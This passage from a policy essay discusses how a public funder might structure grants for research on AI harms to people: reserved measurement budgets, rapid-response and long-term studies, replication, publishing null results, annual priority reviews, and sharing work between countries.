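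The funder should reserve some of its budget for measurement. Otherwise, reviewers have to compare a study that might find no harm with a tool meant to prevent one, and the tool will often sound like better value. The main objection is that a fixed share can lead the funder to support weak studies when it receives too few good ones. Researchers may also relabel their usual work to qualify. The funder can deal with the first problem by carrying unspent money into the next year. It can limit relabelling by requiring applicants to state which quantity the study will estimate and who would use the result.

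Within that share, the programme needs both quick grants and long studies. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, a team with money ready could have surveyed the grieving users within days and contacted them again months later, but an ordinary application would have taken far too long. Quick decisions let through a larger number of badly designed studies, but a funder can reduce that danger by approving teams and basic designs in advance, then releasing the money when such an event happens.

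Long studies can detect harms that develop slowly, but they tie up money that might later be more useful elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues divide technical research in a similar way. They recommend spending less than $10 million within two years on tests of dangerous capabilities, tools for supervising AI and ways of testing groups of agents, and more than $10 million over two to five years on security and infrastructure. For studies of people, the time harm takes to appear is a better basis for this division than the size of the budget.

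Field tests of mitigations also deserve a share of the budget. But the company that runs the product usually has to cooperate, and it may agree to test only the safeguards it expects to succeed. Public money could also pay for product testing that the company should have done itself. The funder could ask the company to pay to run the safeguard, and spend public money on independent researchers who choose which outcomes to measure and analyse the results.

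Replication, or repeating a study to see whether the result holds, can remove many false alarms cheaply. Suppose researchers investigate 100 suspected harms, of which ten are real. If their studies detect 80% of the real harms and wrongly report 5% of the others, they will find eight real harms and four or five false ones. Repeating only those 12 or 13 studies would leave about six real harms and almost no false ones. It would also wrongly dismiss one or two real harms, so a failed replication shouldn't be enough on its own to rule a harm out.

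Replication makes most sense when officials are about to act on a result and the original model is still available. The usual objection is that replication spends money on an old question. With AI, the original product may also no longer exist. Researchers can repeat the study with a newer model, but if the result changes, they won't know whether the first study was wrong or the product improved.

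Researchers should also publish null results, which show no clear effect. If ten teams look for a harm and only the one that finds it publishes, readers will think the evidence is much stronger than it is. A funder can require teams to register their plans before they start, and hold back the last payment until they publish a report. Companies might present a null result as proof of safety, but a study can find no clear effect and still miss a large one. The laboratory trial with biology beginners, for example, couldn't rule out a large benefit from language models. Reports of null results should therefore state how large an effect the study could have missed.

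Every set of priorities needs a review date. The experts in the Delphi study gave their last answers in November 2025, five months before any model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small company. Their views on cyberattacks may have changed since. The 2015 list for children's emergency medicine guided research for about a decade, but a list for AI probably needs to be reviewed every year.

Frequent reviews can discourage researchers from starting long studies, because they may fear losing their funding halfway through. The funder could promise to keep funding existing studies unless they meet stopping conditions agreed at the start, such as losing access to essential data. It would then use the annual review to decide how to spend new money. It could also add questions to a continuing survey, which is much cheaper than recruiting new participants.

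Countries can save money by dividing the work. *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* examined 515 priorities from 51 James Lind Alliance partnerships and found that some partnerships had similar priorities, which researchers could address together to reduce waste. One country might develop a test for AI agents while another designs a survey of people who use AI companions, and each could then use the other's methods. The participants in Singapore thought that even competing countries could share work on risk thresholds and incident reports, because doing so would give away little commercial advantage.

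Findings from one country don't always apply in another. Studies in Denmark and the United States reached different conclusions about AI and jobs, and a Danish study of loneliness may be a poor guide to teenagers in Nigeria. Countries can share tests of a model because the model is the same everywhere, but they need local data on how people use it and who gets hurt. They also need a written agreement on who will do what, or each government may assume that another is paying for the most expensive study.
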